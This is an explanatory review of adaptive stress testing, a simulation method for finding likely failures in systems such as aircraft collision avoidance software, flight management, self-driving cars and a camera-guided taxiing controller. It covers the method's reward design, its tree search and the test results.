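# Influence and limits of Ritchie Lee's adaptive stress testing for validating learning systems

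## How adaptive stress testing finds likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding failures of safety-critical systems in simulation. A search algorithm controls everything random in the simulated world, such as the wind, the manoeuvres of other traffic or sensor noise, and looks for the most likely sequence of these events that ends in a failure. The method grew out of work on aircraft collision avoidance, where failures are so rare that random simulation can run for a very long time without producing one. Researchers have since applied it to cars, ships, taxiing aircraft and language models. AST treats the tested system as a black box, which means the tester runs it without using its internals. This suits software too large or opaque for a mathematical proof, including software with learned components.

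Ritchie Lee is the first author of the two papers that define the method. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented it at an avionics conference in Prague in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in 2020. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-wrote both papers. The other authors came from Carnegie Mellon University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

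Lee's affiliation changes from paper to paper. NASA's record of the 2015 paper lists Lee at SGT, Inc. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a later paper by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues on a comparative version of the method, lists Carnegie Mellon's Silicon Valley campus, and the journal article lists NASA's Ames Research Center. All three addresses are at Moffett Field, California. Robert Moss, who extended the method at Stanford, credits Lee with its "original development" in the acknowledgments of his 2021 master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*.

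### Four different tasks

AST does most-likely failure analysis, only one of four tasks that testers of safety-critical systems can take on. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three of them. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a stated requirement, where a disturbance is anything random in the simulated environment that the search may choose. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure sequence with the highest probability density under a disturbance model, a probability distribution that testers write from expert knowledge or fit to data. Failure probability estimation means computing the total chance of failure when disturbances follow that model. The fourth task, formal verification, is to prove that no disturbance the model allows can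 cause a failure.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose, as a simplified example, that three gusts of wind hit an aircraft one after another. Each gust is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the aircraft fails if the gusts add up to 3 or more.

For falsification, (3, 0, 0) will do: one violent gust and then calm. So will (5, 5, 5).

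The most likely failure is the one with the highest probability density. The density of three such gusts is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2), so the most likely failure has the smallest sum of squares among all those that reach a total of 3. This is (1, 1, 1), which spreads the load evenly. Its squares sum to 3, while those of (3, 0, 0) sum to 9. The ratio of the two densities is e³, so the density is about 20 times higher for three moderate gusts than for a single violent one.

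The sum of the three gusts is normal with variance 3, so the probability of failure, meaning a sum of at least 3, is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3/√3, or about 1.73. That probability is about 4.2%. Verification cannot succeed here because failures exist. If no gust could exceed 0.9, the total could never exceed 2.7, which would prove that failure is impossible.

Knowing the path (1, 1, 1) is not enough to work out the 4.2% failure rate. A second aircraft that failed only when every gust was between 1 and 1.1 would have the same most likely failure, with the same density, but would fail about once in 82,000 flights. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failure individually but puts no useful limit on their total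 probability, which is usually what a regulator wants to know. A Stanford AI Lab post on black-box validation recommends estimating that total with importance sampling, which draws scenarios from a distribution that produces many failures and then uses them to estimate how often failures would occur under the real distribution.

Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure because, they argue, in many domains a hostile enough environment can almost always cause some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line at the last moment, and no controller could avoid it. A list of such cases teaches an engineer little. Many ordinary falsification tools make this problem worse because they minimise "robustness", a measure of how far a run stays from violating the requirement. In the gust example, with gusts capped at 5, such a tool would push towards (5, 5, 5), the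 most severe failure within the cap but one that the disturbance model makes practically impossible. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods, including AST, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored.

A formal proof would settle more than testing can, but it is hard to obtain for a large system. Model checkers and theorem provers struggle at that scale because they examine every state and path of a mathematical model, whereas a simulator can run the full software. According to the paper on the comparative version of AST, the formal studies of the collision avoidance system that Lee's group tested covered only its core components and generally used simplified models of aircraft and pilots.

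### The objective and the reward

AST needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its environment. The system under test is the controller or software whose failures the tester wants to find, and the environment is everything else, such as weather, sensors, pilots and pedestrians. At each discrete time step t, the simulator is in a state s_t, the search supplies a disturbance x_t, the system reacts to what it observes, and the simulator moves to the next state. The disturbance model gives the density p(x_t | s_t) of each disturbance in each state. The tester also defines a set E of failure states. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues define E as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

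The goal is then to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E,

where T is the step at which the run ends. The product is the path likelihood. It takes this simple form because Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time. A tester who wants gusts that persist has to put the persistence into the state.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It has no direct way to handle a constraint, so Lee and colleagues build the goal into a reward with three cases.

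| When | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any step before the end | log p(x \| s) |

The miss distance measures how close a run came to failing. For aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest point. A tester with no such measure can use a large constant instead, but then all runs without a failure get the same final penalty, which gives the search much less guidance.

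The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the path likelihood is a product. Logarithms turn products into sums: log a + log b = log(a × b). They also preserve order, so whichever path has the largest sum of logs has the largest product too. (The journal article credits this step to the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, and its curvature plays no part.)

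If the bonus and penalty are too small, the search can favor a likely path that does not fail. In the three-gust example, with no bonus and a miss distance equal to half the shortfall from 3, the failing path (1, 1, 1) has a total reward of about −4.26. The path (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) falls short by 1.5 and receives a penalty of 0.75, but its gusts are milder, so its total is higher, at about −3.88. A bonus of 100 for failure corrects this. Lee and colleagues require the gap between R_E and −d to be large enough that the search puts reaching a failure first and likelihood second. Koren and colleagues get the same effect with a reward of zero for failure and a heavy penalty for ending without one. That penalty is 10,000 in one of their examples, where a random force can topple a pole balanced on a cart.

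The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. Once the search finds any failure, it looks only for a more likely one.

### Working through random seeds

In the simplest version of AST, the search reads the simulator's full state at each step and picks the disturbance directly. Many simulators do not allow this. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee's group the collision avoidance software as a compiled program that kept hidden internal state between calls.

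Controlling the random-number generator avoids this problem. A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always yields the same numbers. At each step, the search gives the simulator a seed instead of a gust. The simulator sets its generator to that seed, draws a gust from the model, and moves to its next state. It then returns the gust's likelihood, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance, but not the state or the gust itself.

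A tree search also has to return repeatedly to points it has already visited, and a simulator with hidden state has no function for loading an old state. But if all the randomness comes from the seeds, resetting the simulator and replaying the same seeds in the same order leads back to the same state. The search can therefore store a list of seeds instead of the state. The programmer only has to provide a reset, a step function, a test for whether the run is over and a way to set the seed. Large simulators built from many separate modules can usually provide these without being rewritten.

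A drawback of using seeds is that a seed's number doesn't indicate what disturbance it will produce. Seed 41 might produce a gust of 0.2 and seed 42 a gust of −1.7. Finding that seed 41 works well therefore doesn't help the search choose other seeds to try. It can only draw more and keep the good ones.

Hidden state is still a problem in 2026, but the seed trick is no longer the only solution. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) stress-test a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator that joins separately built models, each of which exposes only its inputs and outputs. They train a neural network with a memory of past observations to direct the other ships. Unlike a list of seeds, which works only for the starting state and simulator that produced it, the trained network carries over to new encounters.

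### One iteration of the tree search

The search algorithm in Lee's papers is a modified Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of choices and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well. Each node is a list of seeds, and the root is the empty list. Later work on driving often uses deep reinforcement learning instead of MCTS.

The algorithm resets the simulator and starts at the root. At each node, it first checks whether to try a new seed. If the node has had N visits and fewer than k·N^α seeds have been tried there, the algorithm draws a new one at random. This rule is called progressive widening. Without it, there are so many possible seeds that every visit would try a new one. No seed would get a second visit, so the algorithm could never learn which first moves lead toward failures. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85 in their aircraft experiments.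 With these values, a node with 100 visits holds about 25 seeds, and the root holds about 320 after 2,000 iterations.

If the node already has its quota, the algorithm chooses among the seeds it has tried. It picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward that has followed from this seed, n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it here, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglect: it is large for seeds with few trials and shrinks as the trials add up. The algorithm gives the chosen seed to the simulator, collects the reward for that step and moves down to the next node.

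Eventually the algorithm reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree. It adds that list as a new node and then finishes the run with seeds drawn at random, a stage called the rollout. Random seeds produce disturbances in the proportions set by the disturbance model, so a rollout is an ordinary random simulation. When the run ends, the algorithm works back up the path and updates the average Q for every seed it chose inside the tree. Then it resets the simulator and begins again. With 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps each, one search takes up to 100,000 simulator steps.

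The best run will probably come from a rollout, and the tree does not record individual rollouts, so the algorithm separately stores the highest total reward so far and the seeds that produced it. It outputs those seeds, which an engineer can feed back into the simulator to replay the failure step by step. Sometimes the best run does not end in a failure. Lee and colleagues say this result is ambiguous, because either no failure is reachable from that starting state or the search missed one.

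## Tests on aviation software under development

Lee's group developed AST to test the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was building it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed.

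TCAS makes decisions using a large set of hand-written if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) write in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing any of these rules can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For ACAS X, engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation, weighing safety against unnecessary alerts. ACAS X stores the results in a large lookup table rather than a neural network.

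### Encounters between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues built a simulator around the FAA's compiled prototype. They drew encounters from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records of the whole US airspace. The model supplied starting positions, speeds and headings that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and described how pilots fly when they have no advisory.

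The simulated sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for any later one. During the first delay, they kept flying as they had intended. The search controlled only the pilots' turns and airspeed throughout, and their climbs and descents until they responded to an advisory.

The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of 100 starting situations, though it may have missed some in the other 82. In one of the 18, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. When the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was overhead. ACAS X then reversed its advisory, but the pilot again took time to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

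Other failures involved very sharp turns, or pilots who accelerated hard in the wrong direction before following ACAS X's instructions. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Most failures had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged many of them extremely unlikely in real operations. They did not treat every failure as a bug. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting pilots earlier, but this would cause more unnecessary alerts.

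Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo sampling, which simulates random encounters without steering them. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, for 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more NMACs as the computing time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any of the computing times compared. These times were short, though, and Monte Carlo sampling does find NMACs in ACAS X when it simulates millions of encounters.

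### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

For encounters between three aircraft, the testers placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, all heading for the centre. They drew speeds and altitudes uniformly at random from fixed ranges and set the distances so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 25 of 100 starts, compared with 18 of 100 for two aircraft. These counts can't be used to calculate how much more dangerous three-aircraft encounters are, because the starting situations were artificial and the three-aircraft search ran for half as many iterations.

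The most important of these failures came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft. When two equipped aircraft meet, their systems exchange messages so that they do not both climb or both descend. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately. Suppose A must pass above B and C, and B must pass above C. A then climbs and C descends. B receives conflicting messages to pass below A but above C, so it stays level while the others go around it.

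If aircraft A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, each pair has a sensible arrangement, but the three arrangements cannot all hold at once. Of the eight possible ways to settle the three pairs, six produce a workable order and two produce a circle like this one.

In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X commanded the same vertical rate for all of them. They followed the command and kept approaching each other horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In the example Lee and colleagues describe, the near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred after 38 seconds.

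When the testers reported this, the ACAS X developers said they already knew about the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. Still, AST found this known design flaw in a compiled program without any information about how the coordination worked, which is good evidence that the search can find faults that matter to developers.

### Failures in only one of two systems

A regulator replacing one system with another also wants to know where the new one is worse. Differential AST searches for encounters in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. It runs two simulators in parallel, one with each system, and gives both the same random seed at every step. The simulated pilots therefore behave identically until the systems give different advice. After that, the same seed can produce different disturbances because the aircraft are in different situations.

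The reward adds three parts:

- R_E if the tested system fails, or −d₁ if it does not
- −R_E if the baseline fails, or +d₂ if it does not
- the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both copies

R_E is the failure bonus, as before, and d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances in the two copies. If both systems fail, the bonuses cancel. The highest rewards go to likely paths on which the tested system fails and the baseline keeps the aircraft well apart.

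Lee and colleagues used this method to compare a later prototype of ACAS X with TCAS. They searched from 2,700 two-aircraft starts and kept the 10 best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. Of these, 28 paths, from 10 starts, contained an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They then swapped the two systems, ran the same number of searches, and found 39 paths, from 22 starts, that contained an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X. According to the earlier conference paper, the search from each start took three hours on a single processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours for one direction of the comparison.

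In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, fast enough to close 700 feet during a five-second pilot delay. ACAS X advised both aircraft to level off, but they could not do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in their original directions, which now brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed without an NMAC. Lee and colleagues link the failure to ACAS X's deliberately later alerting, which spares pilots unnecessary advisories but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

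TCAS had trouble with a different kind of encounter. In one, it issued its first advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and their third crossing was an NMAC. ACAS X avoided it by alerting slightly earlier and keeping to its first advisories. Better tracking may have helped, since both systems have to estimate another aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports rounded to the nearest 25 feet.

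### Why the counts are not accident rates

TCAS had 39% more failing paths than ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues found it "reassuring" that this agreed with earlier Monte Carlo studies. The difference grows to 120% when counting the starting situations that led to failures, of which TCAS had 22 and ACAS X had 10.

Neither percentage measures risk, because the search picked disturbances that led to failure, while an accident rate depends on how often those disturbances occur in ordinary flying. Several of the 10 paths kept from one start may be small variations on the same failure, and more computing time could raise either count. The method also leaves out encounters in which both systems fail, although these are part of each system's total risk.

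The ACAS X team already knew that a pilot who accelerated hard against an advisory could cause an NMAC, so the testers also added a large penalty to steer the search away from such paths. This was sensible for finding new problems, but it makes the final count even less useful as an estimate of risk.

The evidence that ACAS X is safer came from ordinary simulation on a much larger scale. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran both systems through nearly 6 million encounters from the radar-based model. The probability of an NMAC was about 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of about 20%. The reduction was about 17% on another set of 75 million encounters, and 54% on a set of 100,000 encounters in which NMACs were far more common. In a separate comparison, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. The differential search is more useful for showing developers which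 situations ACAS X handles worse than TCAS, even though ACAS X is safer overall.

### A flight management system

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applies AST to commercial software that plans an aircraft's path. The researchers worked with GE on a system that was still in development. They tested its trajectory predictor, which takes a list of waypoints and forecast winds and calculates the path for the autopilot to follow. Like ACAS X, the predictor was not a neural network.

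The testers looked for inconsistencies in the predicted turns. The length of a circular arc should equal its radius times its angle in radians, so they counted a failure if the length in the predictor's output differed from this by more than 10 feet.

The predictor needs a complete flight plan before it can calculate anything, so it gives the search no feedback along the way. Running it on partial plans would have been slow and unnecessary. Moss and colleagues therefore treated each waypoint as one step but ran the predictor only once, after the search had chosen all 12. Every step before the end earned a reward of zero. At the end, the reward was

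log p − d for a run without a failure, and 100 × (log p − d) for a run with one,

where p is the likelihood of the chosen waypoints and winds, and d is the miss distance. In this study d becomes negative once the error passes 10 feet, and it keeps falling as the error grows. The search therefore favours severe failures as well as likely ones, whereas the original AST reward ignores severity. The formula has an odd side effect. Multiplying by 100 is a bonus only if log p − d is positive. A mild or very unlikely failure can have a negative score, and multiplying that by 100 makes it much worse.

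The testers compared AST with two other ways of choosing random flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles: direct Monte Carlo sampling and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution to resemble the most promising samples so far. They also sampled routes from a database of real navigation procedures, which the developers were already using for testing.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
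| --- | --- | --- |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Navigation database | 0 | none |

AST produced the most failures, 4,394, but these were not all separate defects. Once the search found a failure, it kept trying similar flight plans to find a better one. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In a less trivial example, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

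The database result suggests that such errors are uncommon on real routes. Zero failures in 5,000 random samples is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. Moss and colleagues say that learning how much each case matters in flight would require running it through the full flight management system.

They also report that AST's failures were more likely than those from Monte Carlo, but their formula for this comparison does not support that conclusion. It divides one log-likelihood by another, and both are negative here, so a ratio above one would mean that AST's failures were less likely. The failure counts do not depend on this formula.

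### What AST contributed to certification

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that their results "contributed to the certification case of ACAS X". In their paper on differential AST, they describe the method as part of "an arsenal of tools the FAA uses" to validate the system.

Both statements come from the testers themselves. The FAA supplied the software and helped fund the work, and the testers were part of the ACAS X validation team, so their findings plausibly informed the decision. However, no public FAA or RTCA document appears to confirm this or explain how much the results influenced the decision.

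The flight management study used AST only to find problems during development, while final certification relied on tests of the software's stated requirements. A follow-up paper by Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021), *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, examined whether AST could also produce evidence for certification. It concluded that AST appears to fit DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and a newer approach called Overarching Properties. This conclusion is a proposal, not a regulator's ruling, and several of the paper's authors had worked on the original study.

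### Later work at NASA

NASA later used AST on ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. They counted a failure when two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. The new search performed significantly better than the old one.

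Lipkis and Agogino (2023) aimed to give the ACAS sXu developers tools for stress testing during development. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, they report that the trained network caused a failure in 97% of attempts. This figure measures how well the network caused failures, and drones in ordinary use would fail far less often.

Besides finding likely failures, Lipkis and Agogino tried to estimate the probability of failure. In a simple runway example, the true probability was about 4.0 in 10 trillion, so ordinary simulation would take about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure. They instead used importance sampling, with the trained network steering 10 million runs towards failure. Their estimate was 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of about 1.4 in 10 trillion.

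Importance sampling can become very unstable in larger problems. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) therefore uses AST only to find a starting point. The algorithm makes random changes to the likely failure that AST found. It rejects any change that removes the failure, always accepts one that makes the failure more likely, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less likely. Over many steps, this produces a varied set of failures in roughly their natural proportions. A related procedure then estimates their total probability. Lipkis and Agogino tested the approach on two simple problems.

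NASA's Ames Research Center has released its AST software as an open-source package called AdaStress. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook lists it as a tool for stress testing safety-critical systems, along with a decision-tree method for finding patterns shared by many failures. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for space systems that can adapt during a mission, also recommends AST as a way to find rare and dangerous conditions in simulation. It adds that NASA centres, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, are exploring related methods.

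## Simulation experiments on driving, taxiing and language models

Neither ACAS X nor the flight management software was a neural network, so those tests could not show how well AST works on systems that learn. Researchers have explored this in simulation, with self-driving cars, an aircraft that steers by camera, air traffic and language models. In several of these experiments, the tested system followed hand-written rules and only the search used machine learning.

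### A car at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), with Lee as a co-author, applied the method to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car with a target speed of 25 miles per hour approaching a crosswalk on an empty two-lane street. The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and used no machine learning. The researchers adapted the rule to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, so the car would stop at the crosswalk. It ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe, but they wanted to show that AST could expose bad driving.

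At each step, the search set six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The disturbance model was a normal distribution centred on zero, so each pedestrian's most likely path was straight ahead at a steady pace. Any collision counted as a failure.

The researchers compared Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which used random seeds, with deep reinforcement learning. They counted calls to the simulator, each of which advances the scene by one time step.

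| Pedestrians at the start | Calls with MCTS | Calls with deep reinforcement learning | Second as a share of first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: One, 2 m from the middle of the near lane | 491 million | 800,000 | 0.16% |
| 2: One, 4 m from the middle of the near lane | 1.85 million | 800,000 | 43% |
| 3: Two, on opposite sides, 2 m and 5 m away | 1.61 billion | 1 million | 0.06% |

The paper puts the share below 1% in every scenario, but this holds only for scenarios 1 and 3. The MCTS figures are also the average number of calls per run, taken over 100 runs and multiplied by 100. Koren and colleagues give this total as the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Deep reinforcement learning needed about a sixth as many calls as a single search in scenario 1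 and a sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2.

Deep reinforcement learning also found more probable collisions than the tree search in all three scenarios, partly because the tree search uses one seed to set every disturbance in a time step. It can't keep a pedestrian's useful movement while removing the sensor error that came with it, so small errors build up along the path.

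### Crashes that are the pedestrian's fault

In scenario 2, the pedestrian walked almost normally, but the car ignored the pedestrian until it had very little time to respond. This is a real fault, which Koren and colleagues suggest fixing by making the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car. The researchers blame the pedestrian for both collisions and say these crashes give the designer no insight into how to improve the car.

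Lee's group chose to look for the most likely failure partly to avoid crashes that no controller could prevent. The crosswalk results show that this isn't enough to rule out such crashes. If a car drives so well that only a reckless pedestrian can cause a crash, the most likely crash will involve a reckless pedestrian.

Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules about how much distance road users must keep and how they must respond when they get too close. For example, a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 9 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity with no reaction delay. If an obstacle is closer than that, the car must brake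 at least that hard.

The tested car again used the Intelligent Driver Model. Corso and colleagues measured the fraction of time steps in which it broke the RSS rules, and counted a collision as a failure only if this fraction exceeded a threshold. They sampled 1,000 runs from each version of the search. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

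Another complaint was that AST kept finding the same crash. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a stopped car. Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. The search then returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the lead car came too close to a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. With this bonus, however, an unusual failure can outscore a more likely one. Most of the failures were still the pedestrians' fault, because the researchers tested the two changes separately.

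Formal rules of blame also give the tester more control over the result. Corso and colleagues warn that the RSS settings affect which failures the search finds. If a developer requires only gentle braking, the car will be to blame for fewer crashes.

Tests of an autonomous ferry in Trondheim had the same problem. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel found that in most collisions another boat hit the ferry while it was stationary, so they counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. The ferry used a hand-designed planner. Another approach is to limit what the adversary can do. The ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues build on a method in which the search picks waypoints for the other ships instead of steering them continuously, and each waypoint must take the ship closer to its destination.

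### Steering an aircraft from camera images

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a learned controller, a neural network that steered a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The network used images taken once a second by a camera on the right wing.

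The researchers kept the network small so that they could analyse it. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, using the brightest parts of each area so that the painted lines would stay visible. The network had 32 ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. It used each image to estimate the aircraft's distance d from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The rudder command was 0.015d + 0.008θ.

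This worked well in ordinary conditions. In 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, it was always within about 1 metre of the centreline, and 0.29 metres away on average.

They then let AST alter the images. A disturbance now consisted of 128 numbers, one for each pixel, which is far too many for a tree search to explore. The researchers reduced this to a single number using Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Given δ and ε, Marabou either produces an image in which changing each pixel by at most δ raises the rudder command by at least ε, or proves that no such image exists. By repeating this with different values of ε, the researchers found the largest possible change in the command and the image that caused it. The search therefore only had to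 choose δ at each step, with a minus sign meaning that the command should go down instead of up.

Marabou can show how far one altered image can turn the rudder, but not whether a series of altered images can take the aircraft off the taxiway. AST searched for such a series, with failure defined as the aircraft moving more than 10 metres from the centreline.

The search found no failure when it could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028, it found one that took 26 steps. At 0.04, pushing the rudder the same way at every step was enough, and the aircraft left the taxiway after 11 steps. At 0.035, this strategy no longer worked, but the search found a better one that turned the aircraft one way first and then sharply the other way. When the search could also choose weaker disturbances, it swung the aircraft back and forth across the centreline until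 it left the taxiway.

To see whether Marabou was necessary, the researchers replaced it with random noise of up to 0.035 per pixel. At each step, they tried 5,000 random disturbances and used the one that changed the network's output most, which took about as long as running Marabou. The aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

A simplified calculation shows why random noise is so much weaker. Suppose every pixel affects the rudder command by the same amount, either up or down. If all 128 pixels change by 0.035 in the harmful direction, the total effect is 128 × 0.035, or about 4.5. Random changes between −0.035 and 0.035 mostly cancel out, and the largest total effect in 5,000 attempts is typically only about 0.8.

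One of the failures also revealed a specific weakness. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where small changes to the image affected the rudder much more than elsewhere. Julian and colleagues checked this by running the same adversary from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed between dashes, but stayed on when it crossed elsewhere. The search had also darkened the lines along the edges of the taxiway, which suggests that the network relied on them. These details are more useful to an engineer than a count of failures, because they indicate where the network needs work.

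### Learned perception in the rain

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues tested software that a self-driving car uses to perceive other vehicles. Neural networks detected vehicles in lidar scans, which measure distances with laser beams, and predicted their paths. A conventional filter tracked the vehicles from one scan to the next. The researchers replayed 123 recorded driving scenes while the search added simulated rain. They counted a failure if the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or got its final position wrong by more than 15 metres in all five of its most confident predictions.

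With up to 2,000 iterations each, AST found a failure in 51% of the scenes in heavy rain, and random sampling found one in 25%. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often failures occur in ordinary rain.

A rival method removed the laser points that mattered most to the detector and found failures in 69% of scenes, but Delecki and colleagues considered such large, targeted changes unlikely in the real world. In a separate test on one vehicle, AST removed 15 points from a single scan, and the system judged the vehicle to be facing almost the opposite way, while the rival method removed 112 points. The test's disturbance model gave each point a 10% chance of disappearing, so each additional missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely.

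Unlike the taxiing aircraft, the car in these tests followed a recording. A perception error couldn't change how it drove, so the experiment does not show which errors would have led to a crash.

### Other drivers and other aircraft

Searching for the most likely failure requires a disturbance model, which may not exist. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a neural network trained to drive fast on a three-lane highway without crashing. The search controlled the eight nearest cars, choosing whether each would change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing. Because drivers react to one another, the likelihood of any combination of eight choices is hard to estimate.

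Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore dropped likelihood from the reward. People labelled traffic situations as safe or dangerous, and a second network learned to predict their labels. The search earned more reward for passing through situations that this network rated as dangerous on the way to a crash. In one of the two starting situations, the tested car broke the RSS rules in a median of 32% of time steps, compared with 21% for a search guided by the distance to the car ahead.

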